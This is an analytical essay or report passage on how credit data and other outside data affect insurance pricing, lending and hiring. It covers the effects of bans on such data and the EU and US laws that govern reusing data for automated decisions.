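The Commission considered several explanations for the link between credit and claims but found too little evidence to choose between them. According to *How Credit Affects Your Insurance Score*, from the advocacy group Demos, an analyst at the group pointed to research suggesting that people with low scores claim more often because they cannot cover a loss themselves. A richer driver might pay to repair a dented door without telling the insurer.

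This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of the Commission's results. If people with low scores were filing extra claims for minor damage, their average claim should have been smaller than everyone else's, but it was about the same size. The explanation also works less well for damage to other people's property, because the other driver usually helps decide whether a claim is filed. Still, a difference in how readily people claim could explain part of the pattern.

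The explanation matters because claims only record what insurers paid, which depends on driving but also on mileage, local crime and whether people report their losses. In the health study, researchers used blood tests to measure need independently of the bills. The Commission had no comparable measure of how well people drove. Devices that record hard braking could supply one, and some in the industry argue that data from these devices support using credit scores.

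#### The arguments for and against

Insurers say the scores let them charge people premiums closer to the cost of insuring them. Without the scores, customers who make few claims pay more to cover those who make many. The Commission said that insurers might be more willing to take on high-risk drivers if they could price the risk accurately, and that automated scoring might reduce costs. It said it had received little hard data on the size of these benefits.

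Consumer groups made two objections, one of which concerns individuals. In Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007), a consumer advocate called it unfair that people with spotless driving records could pay more because of their credit. The claim rates support the factual part of this complaint, since even in the riskiest group most people make no collision claim in a given year. But much the same is true of other pricing factors, such as age, because a careful 18-year-old also pays for the accidents of other 18-year-olds.

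The other objection, made by Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies, is that insurers could price by hair colour if they did not have to show why a characteristic is connected to losses. An insurer could reply that hair colour would be useless unless it predicted claims, and credit does predict them. That reply does not fully answer the objection, because without an explanation nobody can tell whether the correlation will last, or whether a driver could do anything about it by driving differently.

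The pressure to find more predictors continues. Consumer Federation of America (2023) cites marketing in which Verisk, a supplier to insurers, offers "granular data" for dividing drivers into finer risk groups.

The Commission also tried to build a score that predicted claims well but differed less between racial groups. Its attempts included developing the model only on white customers and giving less weight to the credit variables that differed most by race. No version achieved both aims, though the Commission noted that this did not prove such a model impossible. It had changed the inputs and their weights but kept claims as the label, whereas the health-cost algorithm improved when its makers changed the label. An insurer has less room to change its label because it has to pay claims.

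Whether this is objective creep depends on what insurance prices are for. If the stated goal is to match each premium to the expected cost of claims, credit data helped meet it, and the case fails the third part of the test. If the goal is to charge people according to how they drive, the decisions may have moved away from it, but there is not enough evidence to tell how far. It is doubtful that the case meets the fourth part under either goal, since insurers openly chose to use credit history and defended the choice before regulators. Washington State's later ban on credit data could at least show what happens to prices when insurers can no longer use it.

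### Lending and digital footprints

Lenders can define their goal more easily, because they want to be repaid and they record whether they are. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each order works like a small loan. The shop checked a conventional score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and payment records. It also looked at each customer's *digital footprint*, the traces people leave just by visiting or registering on a website.

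The study covered 270,399 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016, of which 254,808 were by customers with a credit bureau score. A customer counted as defaulting if they ignored three reminders and the shop passed the bill to a debt collection agency. About 0.9% of customers with a score defaulted.

The footprint had ten variables, none of which recorded a customer's finances. Berg and colleagues calculated the default rates below for customers with a bureau score. The rates show how strongly a few of the variables were related to default.

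| Footprint variable | Lower-risk customers | Higher-risk customers | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% | Economic status |
| Operating system | iOS: 1.07% | Android: 1.79% | Income |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% | Economic status |
| Route to the shop | Price comparison or similar site: 0.64% | Paid advertisement: 1.11% | Self-control |
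| Time of order | All customers: 0.94% | Night: 1.97% | Self-control |
| Typing of email address | All customers: 0.94% | Contains an error: 5.09% | Care for one's reputation |

The variables were more informative together. Of customers with a Mac and a T-Online address, which came with a fairly expensive internet package, 0.36% defaulted, compared with 4.30% of Android users with a Yahoo address.

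#### How much accuracy improved

The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen customer who defaults than to a randomly chosen one who pays. Guessing would score 50%, and perfect prediction would score 100%.

The credit bureau score alone had an AUC of 68.3%, the footprint alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. The combination was better because the two sources contained mostly different information, with a correlation of only about 10%. Testing on customers whose data had not been used to fit the model lowered the AUCs by less than one percentage point.

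These figures cover only the customers whom the shop allowed to pay later. It had already used both the bureau score and the footprint to turn away anyone with a predicted default rate above 10%. Nobody knows whether those customers would have paid, so the results may not hold for the riskiest applicants.

The shop's records also make it possible to compare decisions before and after it started using the footprint on 19 October 2015. For most smaller orders, it introduced the bureau score on the same day, so their effects cannot be separated. But it had already been using the bureau score for orders above about €1,100 and for some customers unknown to one of its credit bureaus. In that group, the default rate fell by 36%, from 3.62% to 2.33%, while the share of customers allowed to pay later rose slightly from 39.0% to 40.1%. The drop in defaults was about as large after the researchers controlled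 for time trends, the type of product and other differences.

The shop therefore approved about as many customers as before, but the mix of customers changed. People with poor bureau scores and good digital footprints gained access to credit, and some with middling scores and poor footprints lost it.

The change was arguably an improvement for customers with too little credit history for a bureau score. The shop had previously judged them by where they lived, and 11.65% of those it accepted defaulted. When it switched to the footprint, the default rate fell to 6.44%, while the acceptance rate stayed at about 10%. The footprint was a less crude proxy than location, so a reliable customer in a poor area now had some chance of being recognised as reliable.

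#### What the footprint captures

The researchers had no data on customers' incomes, so they could not directly measure how much of the footprint's predictive power came from reflecting income. Instead, they separated the variables that cost money to change, such as owning an iPhone or having a paid email account, from those that don't, such as typing carefully or avoiding advertisements. The first group, which probably reflects income, had an AUC of 61% on its own. The second reached 67%, which suggests that the footprint mostly captured something besides wealth.

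Berg and colleagues interpret much of that remainder as character and reputation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the variables predict default. People who order furniture at three in the morning may be impulsive, but they may also work night shifts or have a new baby. A mistyped email address could come from carelessness, dyslexia or an unfamiliar keyboard. The footprint correlated fairly weakly with age, gender and postcode, but the variables may still stand in for other characteristics that lending laws often protect, such as national origin.

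The label could also have mixed two kinds of customer, as the clinic's did. Some people whose bills went to the collection agency could not or would not pay, and others were disorganised. The agency recovered about 40% of the bills in full. If the footprint had mainly identified people who ignore reminders, it should have done worse at predicting who never paid. When the researchers used that stricter definition of default, the AUC rose slightly. The footprint also kept an advantage when they excluded cases of fraud.

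Among customers who came back later, bureau scores also tended to fall if the footprint had predicted a higher risk of default than the bureau score did. A predicted default rate one percentage point higher from the footprint than from the bureau score was associated with a later drop of about 0.28 points on the bureau's 100-point scale, after controlling for the starting score. Returning customers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that the footprint contained information about how people handle bills in general, not only at the shop.

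#### Repayment as the stated goal

If the shop's goal was to give credit to people who would pay, this is not objective creep. After outside data entered the system, the measured objective improved and the decisions followed that goal more closely.

A public lender might have a broader goal, such as helping people who have been shut out of credit. It would then need to check who was refused credit because of the footprint, as well as who defaulted. For a private shop, the better objection is that the practice is unfair or intrusive, since few people expect their choice of phone to affect whether they can buy a sofa on credit. This objection is about the flow of information and would hold even if the predictions were perfect.

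The footprint could come to measure something else if customers learn how it works. A careful applicant could shop in the afternoon, check the spelling and avoid clicking on advertisements. Berg and colleagues compare this to wearing an expensive suit to a meeting at the bank. They found no sign of such a change in their data, where a model fitted to orders from the first five months predicted defaults in the last five about as well as expected. But the shop had been using the footprint for little more than a year, and its customers had no particular reason to know that their typing affected their credit.

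## What happened when outside data were banned

When Washington State banned credit-based insurance pricing, researchers could compare what the same customers paid with and without the outside data. Such a ban works if prices stop tracking customers' credit, but it will change little beyond the list of inputs if an insurer's other variables can stand in for credit, as postcodes and job status did for the hospital's deleted access data.

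Firms may also ignore a ban or only partly obey it. Even if the banned data no longer influence decisions, those decisions may be no closer to the stated goal, because firms may replace the data with a worse guide.

### The credit gap in home insurance

*Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied home insurance, whereas the Federal Trade Commission had examined car insurance. It linked 70 million policies from 2015 to 2024 to each owner's mortgage, credit score when the mortgage began, and an estimate of the property's average annual damage from disasters. It then divided owners into five equal groups by score. In 2024, owners in the lowest group (below about 671) paid roughly $550 a year more for identical coverage than owners in the highest group (above about 788), a difference equal to 24% of the average premium.

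The gap did not shrink when the researchers took the disaster estimates into account, which suggests it did not arise because people with poor credit live in riskier houses. It was also about the same between owners in the same small census area. Averaged over the whole decade, being in the worst credit group rather than the best added $354 to a premium, about as much as owning a home in the fifth most exposed to disasters rather than the fifth least exposed.

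Some of this gap would exist even if insurers did not use credit data. Owners with high scores may shop around more, or get a discount for buying car insurance from the same company. California, Massachusetts and Maryland have banned credit-based pricing of home insurance since the early 2000s, and the gap there was about $170, against $382 in other states. Credit data could therefore account for more than half of the gap, but these three states may also differ from the others in how they regulate insurance.

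### Washington's short-lived ban

In March 2021 Washington's insurance commissioner issued an emergency rule against using credit information to price car, home and renters' insurance, starting in June. The commissioner argued that the pandemic and the accompanying pause on mortgage payments had made credit histories unreliable. Insurers sued, and in October a judge overturned the rule because the commissioner had not justified treating the matter as an emergency. The commissioner adopted the rule again through the normal process in early 2022, but it stayed on hold until a court struck it down for good in August. The ban was formally in force for only about five months, though some insurers kept credit out of their prices for longer.

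Insurers could comply by replacing the credit part of their pricing formula with a "neutral factor" that was the same for every customer and kept the insurer's total premiums unchanged. For example, two otherwise identical customers who had been paying $1,400 and $1,000 would each pay $1,200. Insurers could also revise their formulas more thoroughly, as long as they left credit out.

Blonz and colleagues compared each mortgage holder's premiums over time, which rules out explanations based on things that stay the same, such as the condition of the house. They then compared the changes across five credit groups, with the middle group as the reference. Policies renew in different months, so similar owners happened to renew just before and just after the ban began. Premiums in the five groups had moved in parallel before the ban.

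Relative to the middle group, premiums fell by about $175 a year for owners with the lowest scores and rose by about $100 for those with the highest, so the gap between them narrowed by about $275. In a separate comparison of policies that renewed each October, the ban removed around 70% of the gap. The effect began to fade after the October ruling, and by September 2022 the gap was back to its old size. This reversal makes the result more convincing, because any other cause would have had to come and go at about the same time as the rule.

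The other 30% could have come from insurers that had not fully complied by October, permitted variables that correlate with credit, or differences in how people shop. The study cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show whether any of the remaining gap arose because permitted variables acted as proxies for credit data.

#### What five months cannot show

Blonz and colleagues conclude that insurers cannot easily reproduce credit-based prices from other variables. The Washington episode alone is weak evidence for this, because insurers that hoped to win in court within months had little reason to do the work of refitting their formulas to past claims. Refitting could have given more weight to any remaining variable that correlated with credit. An insurer that only put in a neutral factor for credit left the weights of the other variables unchanged, so they could not replace it.

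The three states with long-standing bans are more informative on this point because insurers there have had about two decades to find substitutes. The gap in those states is still less than half as large as elsewhere, and similar to Washington's during its ban. The comparison between states is less rigorous than the one within Washington, but both show a smaller gap under a ban.

The ban had little effect on how much coverage people bought, the deductibles they chose or whether they fell behind on their mortgages. Most policies renew once a year, so fewer than half of owners would have renewed during the five months, and many people renew without looking at other offers. Under a permanent ban, owners with good credit might buy less coverage as their prices rose, or insurers might become more selective about whom they accept, but neither would have had much time to happen in five months.

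### Bans on employers' credit checks

Bans on credit checks in hiring have lasted much longer. Employers usually see a report of an applicant's debts and missed payments rather than a score. In a 2012 industry survey, about 47% of American employers said they used these reports. Washington passed the first state ban in 2007, and by 2016 eleven states limited the checks, usually with exemptions for jobs in finance and some other fields. Supporters of the bans argued that the checks punished people for medical debt, unemployment or divorce, and might exclude more minority applicants.

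In *No More Credit Score*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag used counts of employers' requests for credit reports, obtained from Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus. Requests fell by only 7% to 11% in states with bans, relative to states without them. The counts are noisy, cover one bureau and include exempt jobs, but they give little reason to think employers stopped using the data altogether.

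The researchers then compared employment in neighbourhoods with an average credit score below 620 with employment in other neighbourhoods in the same state. They checked whether the difference changed more after a ban than it did in states without one. Employment in the low-score neighbourhoods rose by about 3.7% to 7.5%. To rule out that these neighbourhoods were recovering anyway, the researchers also looked at people who lived near a state border. Those in low-score neighbourhoods became more likely to commute to a state with a ban, even after the researchers allowed for overall employment in each neighbourhood.

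Fewer than a tenth of workers lived in these neighbourhoods, so a gain of up to 7.5% there amounts to less than 1% of all jobs. That makes the gain easier to reconcile with such a small drop in credit checks. Employment fell, in relative terms, in neighbourhoods with average credit scores between 630 and 650, and total employment did not change. The bans seem to have moved jobs from people with mediocre credit to people with bad credit.

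Neighbourhood averages cannot show whether the people who got the jobs were the ones with bad credit. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) addressed this more directly with a national survey that followed individuals. It had no credit reports either, so it used people who said their household had recently failed to meet all its essential expenses as a proxy for those with bad credit. In another survey, 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills had low credit scores, compared with 19% of everyone else.

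After a ban, unemployed people in this group found work about 28% faster than similar people in states without one, or an estimated seven weeks or so sooner. Before the bans, 21.5% of the group found a job within three months, compared with 27.2% of other job seekers, and the improvement was enough to close that gap. Only people whose last job was in a field the ban covered saw the improvement. A stronger local economy should have helped people from exempt fields too.

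#### Black job seekers

The results for Black applicants were worse. Using a large census survey, Ballance and colleagues found that a ban raised unemployment among Black workers by about one percentage point relative to other groups. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by three percentage points. Black workers who got a job were also four percentage points more likely to lose it involuntarily. According to an abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the researchers used a monthly national survey and state unemployment insurance records to compare places, periods and types of job that the bans covered with those they did not.

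These findings do not contradict the gains for people with poor credit. Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, but many have good credit, and a ban stops them from showing it to an employer. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job seekers in the states with bans to test this. When they changed their sample and definitions to match the monthly survey, their estimate moved closer to Bartik and Nelson's. Part of the difference between the studies may therefore come from different definitions of unemployment and finding a job.

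### What employers used instead

Ballance and colleagues also examined the text of about 74 million online job advertisements. After a ban, the share that asked for a college degree rose by about five percentage points, or roughly a quarter, in cities with low credit scores, relative to other cities in the same state. The average experience required rose by about three months, also roughly a quarter.

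The new requirements could hurt Black applicants even if every employer applied them evenly. Neighbourhoods where more residents are Black have fewer graduates for each person with a fair or good credit score. A Black applicant is therefore more likely to lose out when an employer asks about degrees instead of debts. The advertisements show that requirements changed, but not which applicants employers turned down as a result.

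*The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022) reports that vacancies fell more in counties where many residents had low credit scores, and less in occupations where employers commonly have other information about applicants. Employers with a substitute for credit data apparently went on hiring much as before.

Bartik and Nelson put more weight on interviews. They estimate that the random error in other screening tools, such as interviews, has a standard deviation about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. A credit report is then more useful to a Black applicant, because the employer's other information is less reliable.

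In an invented example, Black and white applicants have the same average ability and the same spread of ability, and an employer hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least one standard deviation above average. A credit report measures ability with an error as large as the spread of ability. An interview is equally accurate for white applicants, but its error is 60% larger for Black applicants. The results below assume that all these quantities follow normal distributions and that the employer combines the measurements in the best possible way.

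| Applicants and information | Variation in ability that the employer can detect | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| White, interview and credit report | 67% | 11.0% |
| White, interview only | 50% | 7.9% |
| Black, interview and credit report | 58% | 9.5% |
| Black, interview only | 28% | 3.0% |

As with Reich's lender, less information moves the estimates towards the average, so fewer people meet the hiring threshold. Black applicants lose much more than white applicants, although the groups are equally able and the employer treats their credit reports identically. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies would have to lower the threshold, but Black applicants would still end up with a smaller share of the jobs. The direction of the effect depends on the employer being selective. If it rejected only the few applicants who seemed worst, less information would help the group that is harder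 to judge.

Laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms raise a similar problem. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), researchers sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Applicants with a criminal record were much less likely to get a reply, but the results also supported the concern that hiding records encourages employers to guess from race who has one. Because the applicants were fictitious, the researchers could control what employers saw, which was not possible in any of the credit-check studies.

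### Why substitution may be stronger in hiring

In many states, home insurers must file their pricing rules with a regulator. One Allstate filing in Oklahoma sets out 97 steps for calculating a premium. A regulator can check that the insurer has removed the credit step. Hiring managers weigh reports, interviews and explanations informally, so there is seldom a formula to inspect. If a manager gives more weight to gaps in employment history after a ban, probably nobody else will know.

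The two bans also left insurers and employers with different options for replacing credit data. Washington offered insurers a ready-made replacement that treated every customer alike. Insurers already used the owner's claims history and many details of the house, and credit had been useful because it added information beyond these. An employer with forty applicants for one job cannot treat them all alike, so it has to choose by some other means, and adding a degree requirement to an advertisement takes almost no effort.

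Part of the apparent difference between the insurance and hiring results may be due to timing, since the comparison is between five months of neutral insurance factors and several years of hiring. In the neighbourhood study, the employment effect became statistically significant only in the second year after a ban, and Washington's insurance rule would have ended by then.

The insurance and hiring evidence also concerns different kinds of substitution. In insurance, the worry was that other variables would restore the old pattern, in which low-credit customers paid more. In hiring, the old pattern weakened and a new one appeared, in which employers asked for more education and experience and Black applicants did worse. This falls outside the test for objective creep because data were removed from the decision, not added to it, but it shows that removing data can also lead to a shift that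 lawmakers didn't plan.

People made most of these hiring decisions, so the studies are only an indirect guide to automated screening. A hiring model retrained without credit data would automatically shift weight to correlated inputs. It would also leave a record of the new weights, making the substitution easier to find.

### Whether decisions came closer to the goal

Washington's ban probably made home insurance premiums less accurate, if an accurate premium is one that matches the owner's expected claims. Blonz and colleagues had average claims by postal area, but not claims for individual policies. Owners in areas with lower credit scores claimed more often. Their claims were smaller on average, but insurers still paid out more relative to the amount of cover.

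If premiums should instead follow the danger to the house, the ban probably helped. In 2024, each extra dollar of predicted disaster damage added about $1.10 to premiums for owners in the lowest credit group and about $0.90 for those in the highest. The researchers think the most likely reason is the one Demos gave for car insurance, that people with low scores cannot cover a loss themselves. Small, frequent claims fit this explanation better in home insurance than in the Commission's car data. Poor maintenance is a less likely cause, because the gap was nearly as large among houses less than 15 years old.

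The commissioner had instead argued that pandemic relief had made credit a less accurate guide to risk. Testing this would require data on claims as well as prices, to compare Washington owners' claims with what they would have paid with and without credit data.

Lawmakers who banned credit checks in hiring wanted to help people with poor credit, and the neighbourhood and survey studies suggest that they did. They also wanted to help minority applicants, but there the bans seem to have backfired. Employers want to hire people who will do the job well, and the evidence on how the bans affected that is mixed. Friedberg and colleagues found that financially distressed people hired after a ban stayed in their jobs longer than before, relative to similar people elsewhere, which gives no sign that employers were choosing badly. Bartik and Nelson found that involuntary job losses rose among Black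 new hires, which suggests that employers were making more mistakes with those applicants. Both studies use how long a job lasted to assess the hire, which is an imperfect measure of how well the person did the work.

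## What the law says about reusing data

Washington's insurance rule banned one specific kind of data. Most data laws are more general, and restrict which data an organisation may use, what it may use them for, or what outcomes its decisions may have. Objective creep shows up in whom a system selects, so a rule about outcomes seems most likely to catch it. But most of the main rules restrict data or purposes, and some explicitly allow data to move from one domain to another.

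### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to use it only in ways compatible with those purposes. A lender that lawfully holds somebody's repayment history can still break the rule by passing it on for an incompatible purpose.

An organisation does not have to show that a new purpose is compatible with the original one if the person consents to the reuse. The same applies if an EU or national law authorises the reuse and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as tax collection or social security. The GDPR also treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards. Its preamble excludes statistics that support decisions about particular people, so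 a clinic could not count training its model as statistics if it uses the model to choose whom to telephone.

In all other cases, Article 6(4) lists five factors for the organisation to consider. The table applies them to the invented clinic's purchase of credit records.

| Factor | The clinic's purchase |
|---|---|
| Any link between the old and new purposes | Weak: lenders wanted to know who would repay, and the clinic wants to know who will attend |
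| The context of collection, especially the person's relationship with the organisation | Counts against the clinic: borrowers dealt with a lender and had no reason to expect a clinic to see their file |
| The nature of the data | Mixed: the GDPR gives no special protection to repayment histories, but it does to health data, and the clinic combines the two |
| The possible consequences for the person | Apparently mild: a telephone call, or no call |
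| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation | Partial: the clinic can encrypt the records, but its staff have to know whom to call |

The GDPR does not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for passing. A careful assessor would probably reject the purchase or tell the clinic to ask for consent, because the link between the purposes is weak and the patients would likely be surprised. Purpose limitation would then have prevented objective creep, but only by coincidence, since the assessor would have objected to the clinic seeing credit files and not to calls going to patients whom they rarely help.

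If the clinic instead uses its own billing records, which show who pays late, the reuse has a much better chance of passing. Patients already deal with the clinic, no new organisation sees their data, and running appointments is closely related to collecting payment for them. But if the billing records identify poorer patients as accurately as the credit records did, the weekly calls will again save 10 visits instead of 19.

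An assessor considering the consequences could notice this by asking who has dropped off the list. The new list includes 20 fewer patients who would forget their visit, and calls would have saved 12 of those visits. An assessor who thinks only about the people on the new list will see a harmless telephone call. Article 6(4) does not require anyone to compare the two lists, and the assessment should take place before the reuse begins, when there may be no second list to examine.

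### Trying to compute compatibility

*Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (Biega, 2023) investigated whether software could carry out the Article 6(4) assessment. The test case was a film service that wants to add a new genre and use its customers' existing ratings to recommend films in that genre. Biega tried two ways of measuring the link between the old and new purposes, using 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people.

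One measure of overlap between two genres was how many films belong to both. Adding action films to a service that recommends adventure films scored a fairly high 0.56, which seems reasonable. But adding children's films to a service that recommends animation scored 0.79, which could surprise adults without children, and adding comedies to a service that recommends children's films scored 0.34, although some comedies are unsuitable for children.

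The other measure was whether people who rate one genre highly also tend to rate the other highly. Drama and romance had a correlation of 0.73. But some people give high ratings to everything, which can make unrelated genres look similar.

Nobody knows what score on either measure would count as compatible in law. The measures also stop working if the task changes, for example from recommending films to guessing a customer's age. Biega concluded that software cannot do the whole assessment but can supply evidence to the person doing it.

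Under the correlation measure, the clinic would check whether people who pay late also miss visits. They do, which is why the credit records improved its predictions. But the same correlation filled the list with poorer patients, and it would now count as evidence that lending and predicting attendance are compatible purposes.

Biega's proposal about *when* to assess reuse is more promising. The GDPR does not define reuse, so an organisation that merges two datasets but keeps the same task may think it has nothing to assess. Biega argues that merging data, changing the algorithm or gaining a different mix of users should each prompt a new assessment, and that organisations should monitor their systems continuously. Biega also warns that people who reuse data carelessly "might inadvertently optimize for inappropriate prediction proxies", which is close to a description of objective creep.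 Monitoring would reveal the clinic's problem only if somebody tracked the number of visits saved as well as prediction accuracy.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

One rule in the EU's AI Act comes close to explicitly covering data from other domains. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) has banned AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment. The first is detrimental or unfavourable treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected". The second is treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as governments.

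The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these terms broadly. Treatment can be unfavourable without causing any particular harm, so singling somebody out for a fraud inspection is enough. The ban still applies when a person makes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important part in it. The guidelines are not binding, but their examples give the best indication of what the European Commission means by "unrelated".

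| Purpose of the score | Data the Commission treats as relevant | Data the Commission treats as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tax returns to inspect | Income, assets, family members | Social habits, internet connections |
| Finding fraud in household allowances | Lawfully collected data that matter for allocating the benefit | A spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, having an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work |
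| Deciding who gets state help with employment | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |
| Pricing insurance | Speeding recorded by a device in the car, for car insurance | Spending data from a bank, for life insurance |

Ordinary credit scoring, insurance pricing and fraud detection remain legal if they serve a specific lawful purpose, use relevant data and treat people proportionately. For example, a lender may score applicants on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and a company may use a customer's past transactions to look for fraud.

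Under the European Commission's guidelines, data are related to the purpose if they have an "apparent connection" to it, which officials and courts judge case by case. A statistical correlation is probably not enough. Having an internet connection might well correlate with benefit fraud, and a life insurer would have little reason to collect spending data unless they predicted something, yet the guidelines treat both as unrelated. This reading is sensible, because the ban would cover almost nothing if every variable that improved a score counted as related. However, officials and courts may disagree about which connections are apparent.

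Amnesty objects to the Danish benefit-fraud models using foreign ties as a sign of fraud, and the example of a spouse's nationality supports its objection. The Danish authority could reply that ties abroad are relevant to whether somebody still lives in Denmark.

The clinic's case is also uncertain. The European Commission counts paying debts as social behaviour and considers that rewarding some people can amount to treating others unfavourably, so leaving a patient off the call list might count as unfavourable treatment. A shortage of money can make it harder to get to a medical appointment, so a patient's debts may be relevant even though they seem unrelated. If a regulator accepted that connection, the clinic could keep its model, even though it tends to select patients whom calls do not help.

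Objective creep could also fall outside the ban when the data are plainly relevant. Flight records are good evidence of where somebody lives, so they would probably count as related in a scheme like HMRC's Child Benefit checks, even if missing return journeys led the scheme to select the wrong families. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that scoring systems outside the ban must still comply with the GDPR, including purpose limitation.

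### Rules for particular sectors

Some laws specify which data an organisation may use for a particular decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 2026, requires lenders to judge borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It forbids lenders to use information from social networks or specially protected data such as health records.

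A regulator can enforce a rule like this by checking a model's inputs, without knowing how the model works. But the source of data does not reliably show whether they serve the stated goal. A lender subject to the directive would struggle to argue that a typing error in an email address is an economic circumstance, yet at the German furniture shop such details helped to identify customers who would pay. Records of a borrower's spending are much easier to justify under the directive, but they could still change whom a lender favours in ways nobody intended.

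The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, trace the difference to the 1970s, when European countries applied a common set of privacy principles to all kinds of organisations, while the United States applied them seriously only to the government and to credit reporting.

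The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a credit bureau to supply a report on somebody only for certain purposes, including lending, employment and *insurance underwriting*, which means deciding whether to insure somebody and on what terms. The act therefore authorises the credit-based car insurance pricing that the Federal Trade Commission studied. An insurer that charges somebody more because of a credit report has to tell them, but it does not have to show that the report is related to how they drive. States can impose stricter rules, as Washington tried to do.

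American law allows insurers to base prices on people's debts, while the European Commission's guidelines treat a life insurer's use of bank spending data as unacceptable. The data and the type of insurance differ, but the contrast suggests that whether two domains count as "related" depends partly on what a country is used to.

The clinic would have a harder time under the American act, which does not list predicting missed appointments as a permitted purpose. It could ask patients for written permission, or argue that it has a legitimate business need connected with a transaction the patient started.

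Colorado regulates outcomes. Its 2021 law on insurers' use of external consumer data covers sources such as credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education and occupation. Insurers may use these data, and models built on them, unless the result is unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Discrimination is unfair under the law if three conditions hold:

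- The data or model correlates with the protected characteristic.
- Using it leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for the group.
- Those outcomes go beyond what a reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including expected losses, would justify.

Applying Colorado's law means examining how a model affects people, so of these laws it comes closest to checking the effective objective. However, it covers only shifts that harm protected groups. If credit data led an insurer to favour people who can afford to pay for small repairs themselves over people who drive carefully, that shift alone would not trigger the law. Even if it also harmed a protected group, the insurer could point out that people who claim less often cost it less.

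The US Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records, lets an agency share them without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose of collection. The GDPR similarly allows reuse for compatible purposes. Amendments to the Privacy Act in 1988 added rules for *computer matching*, in which agencies compare sets of records to check, for example, who is eligible for a benefit. The agencies must sign a written agreement that sets out the purpose, legal authority and expected results, and a board within each federal agency must approve it.

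In the United States, before an agency cuts or suspends someone's payments because of a match, it generally has to verify the information independently, notify the person and give them time to contest it. A similar rule in Britain would have stopped HMRC from suspending Child Benefit before making enquiries. The American rules let agencies use data from other domains but limit the harm from a bad match. They do less to show whether the matching selects the right people, because the matching agreement must include an estimate of any savings but not of how many eligible people the match will flag.

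### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to reuse data for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes two changes that would particularly affect reuse:

- Pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means of identifying the people concerned. Purpose limitation would then not apply to that organisation's use of the data.
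- Companies could rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, to train or operate AI systems, subject to certain conditions.

Governments have since rejected part of the proposal. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft compromise in the spring dropped the new definition of personal data. It also dropped a broader definition of scientific research, which could have widened the research exemption from the compatibility test. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed these changes but still wants the EU to reject the whole package.

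The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data and proposed new rules on pseudonymisation. The position would also let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data they have not pseudonymised, though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's reported objections were about cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was not necessarily against AI training.

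None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council. Rudl reported that this should happen in February 2027. But *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv on 7 December 2026, says that talks in Parliament have paused because of divisions within its largest political group, the EPP. The current GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

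#### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly want to reduce the cost of complying with EU rules. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the expected saving at €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, including changes unrelated to AI training. Business federations in the Nordic countries want the simplification to go further.

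Easier reuse could also help some of the people the data describes. Reich's lender made better decisions about disadvantaged applicants when it had more information about them. The proposals do not distinguish this kind of reuse from reuse that makes a system worse at its task.

Opponents think the proposals give AI companies too much freedom. EDRi fears that a special rule on legitimate interest would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the Council's text would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who were never the company's customers. It says the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties, and that large American firms would benefit most because they hold the most data.

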